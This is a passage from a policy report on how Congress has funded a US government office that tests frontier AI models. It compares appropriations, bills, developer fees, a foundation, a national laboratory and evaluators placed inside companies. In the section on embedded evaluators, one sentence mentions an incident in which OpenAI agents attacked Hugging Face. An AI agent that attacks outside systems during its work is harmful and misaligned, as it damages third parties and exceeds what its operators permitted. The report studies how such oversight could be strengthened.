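| FinCEN, 2023 | $190M; about 300 staff | Fines for banks that fail to report | 4.6M suspicious-activity reports | Police search them by name; about 95% of cash reports unopened |
| FAA on the 737 MAX | About 45 people overseeing 1,500 at Boeing | Certification and grounding | Extensive, but misleading about MCAS | Missed the flaw, then waited after the first crash |

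## Why did Congress not provide more, and how else could the work be paid for?

The office's funding stayed near $10 million for a different reason each year. For fiscal 2024, its supporters had asked for that amount. Congress then froze most budgets for 2025, repeated the figure for 2026, and has not finished the bill for 2027. Some Republicans disliked the Institute from the start, but Congress can also keep a new office small by repeating last year's budget, even if no one opposes the office.

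### What supporters asked for

On 5 January 2024, Republican senators Todd Young and Mike Rounds and Democrats Martin Heinrich and Maria Cantwell asked the Senate's appropriators for $10 million to establish the Institute. They wrote that NIST would use this "initial funding" to hire experts in red-teaming and capability evaluation, help form a joint research centre, and support its consortium of companies and universities (Office of Senator Young, 2024). Congress agreed two months later, but NIST had to find the money in its existing budget.

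On 23 April 2024 a larger coalition of more than 80 companies, universities and campaign groups urged Congress to provide much more, the whole $47.7 million increase that NIST wanted for AI in 2025. The letter, posted by the Federation of American Scientists (2024), had an unusually broad range of signatories, including Microsoft, Amazon, OpenAI, Palantir, the American Civil Liberties Union and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns that advanced AI could wipe out humanity. The signatories argued that AI governance can't work without technical standards and test methods, and that NIST's decaying buildings were making its researchers less productive.

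In May 2024 Axios reported that a group of senators wanted to raise non-defence spending on AI to $32 billion a year. They suggested covering the gap with emergency legislation. This would have helped because emergency money doesn't count against spending caps, but the Institute got only another $10 million.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025) and its allies sent the Senate a similar letter on 15 May 2025, but the coalition had shrunk to 24 organisations. Anthropic, which had not signed in 2024, signed this time, but OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon were missing. The letter doesn't explain their absence. The coalition still asked for $47.7 million, a figure from Biden's last budget. Trump had published only an outline of his own budget, with a single line for NIST and nothing about its AI work, so the coalition was asking Congress for an increase that the new administration had not requested.

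### Caps, repairs and local projects

The Fiscal Responsibility Act of 2023, which ended a debt-limit standoff, capped total spending for fiscal 2024 and 2025. The cap on non-defence programmes rose by only about 1 percent in the second year. Congress divides the total among twelve bills, and the one that funds the Commerce Department also pays for NASA, the FBI and the census. Any extra money for the Institute therefore had to come from other programmes. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* describes balancing "competing priorities" with "limited resources".

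House Republicans made it harder to increase funding for AI work in 2024 by seeking cuts to non-defence programmes in general, including 6 percent from NIST. The AI work also competed with repairs for money. For 2025 NIST wanted nearly $312 million for its facilities, Axios reported, more than six times the increase it wanted for AI.

The caps kept Congress from being generous, but the sums at stake for the Institute were tiny. The $84 million a year that IFP thought the office needed is about 0.1 percent of the $81 billion total in the Senate's 2027 bill.

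The Federation of American Scientists' *A NIST Foundation to Support the Agency's AI Mandate* lists the Act's limits for 2026 to 2029 among the reasons for NIST's shortage of money. Yet NIST's total budget rose by 60 percent in 2026, with nearly all of the increase going to projects that members of Congress had chosen. Appropriators can also find money for an office whose work they want. The Senate bill would give BIS $414.2 million in 2027, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans' *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*. The increase of $179 million over 2026 is about eighteen times the AI office's whole appropriation.

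The House Appropriations Committee (2026) proposes cutting NIST's budget by $547 million in 2027, to $1.3 billion, while keeping $275 million for outside research projects. The AI office would get up to $15 million, a little over half of what NIST requested, and up to $8 million would go to training emergency workers to fly drones.

Some of the $15 million would go to grants for making AI chips more secure and verifying their location. If NIST spent a third of it on those grants, the office would again have $10 million for everything else.

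For 2026, Congress set a minimum for NIST's AI work in general and a maximum for the office that tests frontier models. It told NIST to spend "no less than" $55 million on AI research and measurement, and "up to" $10 million on the office, according to Federal Budget IQ.

A lack of local support probably hurts the institute's twenty testers in Maryland more than the spending caps do. A research project in a member of Congress's district, by contrast, is backed by a university that will notice if the funding stops.

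### The case against the Institute

Many Republicans saw Biden's AI policy as a step towards government control of speech and technology. The party promised in its 2024 platform to repeal Biden's executive order on AI, arguing that it held back innovation and imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas" on the technology. When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the Institute in June 2025, he said that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security".

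One argument against more funding is that voluntary guidance doesn't stay voluntary, because regulators can adopt it later and companies start treating it as a rule. The Biden White House lent this argument some support when it told Congress that regulators could use the Institute's guidance when writing and enforcing rules. Congress had also never voted to create the Institute, so a member could oppose funding it without opposing AI testing.

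Other attacks targeted NIST as a whole. For fiscal 2026, the Trump administration wanted to cut the agency's budget by $325 million, more than a quarter. According to MeriTalk, one reason it gave was that NIST had funded curricula promoting "a radical climate agenda". A House panel rejected the cut and proposed nearly $123 million more.

This opposition had little visible effect on the votes. According to *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (C-J-S)*, a newsletter by fedbudgetguy that tracks these bills, the 2026 law, which included the office's $10 million, passed by 397 to 28 in the House and 82 to 15 in the Senate. The administration later asked to more than double the office's budget, so it seems to have objected much more to the Institute's purpose under Biden than to government specialists testing models. The hostility probably hurt the office most in 2025, when the administration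 had just revoked Biden's order and was unlikely to seek more money for an office set up to support that order.

### The bill of June 2026

Congress has funded the office since 2024 even though no law establishes it. Without an authorising law, appropriators have no agreed figure to aim for. House rules also let members object to money for unauthorised programmes, but the House often waives those rules. A Commerce Secretary can rename or close the office, because it exists only by the department's decision.

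On 25 June 2026 the House science committee voted unanimously for Representative Jay Obernolte's bill, which would write the office into law and authorise $20 million a year from fiscal 2027 to 2032. Obernolte called that figure "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, then withdrew the amendment. He told the committee, "It is not possible right now to know exactly how much money is required," Roll Call reported.

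The bill also caps the number of "critical technical experts" the office could hire. Obernolte proposed an amendment to remove the cap but withdrew that too, acknowledging that the right number wasn't clear yet. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, supported a higher budget but did not want the budget question to endanger the bill.

Obernolte was right that nobody knew the exact sum, but there were estimates. IFP's estimate of $84 million and the British institute's budget of roughly $80 million are both about four times what the committee approved. On the same day, the committee advanced five other bills that would give NIST more work, including a programme to track flaws in AI systems and better measurement of data centres' energy and water use.

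The $20 million is also less than the $27 million the administration requested for 2027. Appropriators who want to spend less than the request could point to the lower figure.

Obernolte was also working with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, on a wider bill that would establish the office, set safety rules for frontier models and override many state AI laws. Including the office in a large bipartisan bill might help it become law, but this bill would also tie it to a fight over states' rights to regulate AI.

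The 2027 appropriation moved slowly for reasons that had little to do with AI. Kuo (2026) reported in *Inside (the Beltway) Scoop* that Senate appropriators postponed a session planned for 4 June, apparently in part because of a dispute over a Justice Department fund. The American Action Forum reported that the two chambers still disagreed about total spending at the end of June. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released the text of its bill on 12 November, six weeks into the fiscal year, and its published summary does not include a figure for the AI office. Obernolte's bill will lapse if it does not become law before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

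| Date | Proposal | Sum | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | Four senators' letter | $10M for the Institute | Granted, from existing NIST funds |
| April 2024 | Letter from more than 80 organisations | $47.7M more for NIST's AI work | Not provided |
| May 2025 | Letter from 24 organisations | $47.7M more for NIST's AI work | Not provided |
| May 2026 | House appropriations bill for 2027 | Up to $15M, including chip grants | Awaiting a final bill |
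| June 2026 | Obernolte's bill | $20M a year authorised | Approved in committee |
| June 2026 | Obernolte's amendment | $100M a year authorised | Withdrawn |

### A separate office with the power to refuse

The U.S. Senate's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024), a bill that Mitt Romney and four other senators introduced that December, would have created an AI Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department and authorised $50 million for it. The office would have designed a test for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber dangers. Developers would have had to run the test and submit the results before releasing a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The office could then have opened a review of up to 90 days and banned the release if the risks were too high. Anyone who knowingly defied a ban would have faced up to ten years in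 prison.

This design addresses the shortages of money and legal power. But it leaves testing to the developer, so a weak test could still mislead the office unless its staff knew enough to notice. Politics could also have influenced the office, because the President would have chosen its head, with the Senate's consent, and a company could have appealed a ban to the Commerce Secretary, whom large developers can lobby.

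One of the sponsors, Jerry Moran, was the senior Republican on the subcommittee that funds the Commerce Department. But the bill lapsed when that Congress ended, two weeks after the senators introduced it.

The bill also contained two remedies for the shortage of specialists that Congress could adopt separately. First, it would have let the office hire up to 50 people outside the usual civil-service rules, at salaries set by its head. Higher pay makes recruiting easier, but on a fixed budget it reduces the number of people the office can hire. Using IFP's cost figures, $10 million pays for about 22 people, or about 15 if each earned $200,000 more.

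The office's head could also have dismissed those 50 people outside the usual rules, so a tester with an unwelcome finding would have had less protection. That is a concern in an office whose director the administration fired within days in April 2026.

Second, eight agencies, including the National Security Agency and the Department of Energy, would each have had to lend the office at least one employee for at least a year. This would have been a firmer commitment than the existing taskforce, whose members do the work alongside their other jobs. The office would have gained specialists who already had security clearances, at little cost if their home agencies kept paying them.

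But people on loan expect to go back, so a hacker from an intelligence agency may hesitate to publish a flaw that the agency would rather use. Also, two of the eight agencies were NIST and BIS, so some of the loans would only have moved people around within the Commerce Department.

### Fees on developers

Congress could instead charge the companies whose models the office tests. This would largely avoid the caps, because Congress subtracts fee income from the cost of a programme. The Commerce Department's Patent and Trademark Office already works this way. Under the House bill, it would have $5.16 billion in 2027, all from fees.

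To raise IFP's $84 million, 15 developers would have to pay an average of $5.6 million each. A flat fee of that size would take about 1 percent of revenue from a company earning $500 million a year, the threshold for California's strictest duties, and a far smaller share from the largest developers. A fee based on revenue would therefore be fairer. New York's financial regulator, which houses the state's new AI office, already charges the banks and insurers it supervises.

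A fee fixes the shortage of money but doesn't give the office access to models or the power to block them. It can also make an overseer too attentive to the companies that pay. American drug companies have paid fees to the Food and Drug Administration since 1992, and every five years they negotiate the deadlines the agency promises to meet in return. The fees pay for more reviewers and faster decisions, but critics argue that the deadlines pressure reviewers to approve drugs.

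Congress could reduce the risk by setting the fee in law, so that a company could not withhold it after a bad result. Politics could still affect the budget, because appropriators could limit how much fee income an AI office may spend each year, as they do with the Patent Office.

### A foundation or a national laboratory

A NIST foundation would be a charity, authorised by Congress, that raises private money for the agency's work. It would be modelled on the CDC Foundation, which supports the government's public health agency. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the CDC Foundation has raised $2.2 billion since 1995, or about $75 million a year. A tenth of that yearly amount would nearly double the AI office's budget. A NIST foundation could pay for fellowships, prizes for new benchmarks, and quick evaluations of new models without going through government procurement.

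A foundation would take time to set up, however. Congress authorised a similar one for the Department of Energy in 2022, but its first board did not take office until May 2024.

The obvious danger is to independence, because AI developers would be natural donors. The Federation of American Scientists describes allegations that the National Football League, while funding a study of brain disease through a similar foundation, tried to influence who received the money. Coca-Cola gave the CDC Foundation money for research on obesity and diet. To limit donors' influence, the proposal would ban anonymous gifts and give donors no say over projects. Those rules would help, but staff would still know which company might stop giving after a critical report. Excluding developers would be safer, and philanthropies were already spending heavily on AI.

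The Federation of American Scientists also wants a national AI laboratory for the Commerce Department. The government would pay for it and an outside organisation would run it, much as the California Institute of Technology runs the Jet Propulsion Laboratory for NASA. Its researchers would not be civil servants, so it could compete better with AI companies on pay. This is a good but expensive answer to the shortage of people. A comparable software laboratory has about 700 staff and costs $130 million a year, thirteen times the AI office's appropriation.

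New laboratories of this kind have recently taken about 18 months to establish. The department would also have to show that it had enough expertise to judge the laboratory's work, so it could not delegate all the work and let its own office decline.

Such a laboratory has some distance from politicians, but its sponsor sets its goals and decides whether to renew its contract. When the Department of Energy tightened oversight of its laboratories, it drew complaints of micromanagement. The proposal assumes that freedom to publish will attract researchers who would never join the civil service. After the halt to CAISI's reports, recruits would have good reason to want that freedom written into the laboratory's contract.

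### Evaluators inside the companies

Placing independent evaluators inside the companies would give them access before there is a model to release, which none of these designs would do by itself. The evaluators could watch the red team, see whether it stopped after an afternoon, and examine models that the company uses only internally. They might also learn of an incident like the OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face without waiting for a report.

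Placing evaluators at AI companies need not cost much. Four at each of the five leading American developers would make 20 people, costing about $9 million a year at IFP's costs. That would use almost all of the current appropriation, so the office would need a second budget of about the same size to analyse what they found. It would also need a law, or the companies' agreement, to give the evaluators access.

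Evaluators who work beside a company's staff every day may come to see problems as the company does. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission normally moves its resident inspectors at nuclear power plants to another site after at most seven years. AI evaluators would probably have to move much sooner, since many could hope for a job at the company they were evaluating, at several times their government pay.

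It also matters who chooses and pays the auditors. The Federation of American Scientists has proposed a clearinghouse that would assign auditors to audits, so that a company could not pick a lenient one. AI evaluators on a developer's payroll would have the same conflict of interest as the Boeing employees who checked the 737 MAX for the government.
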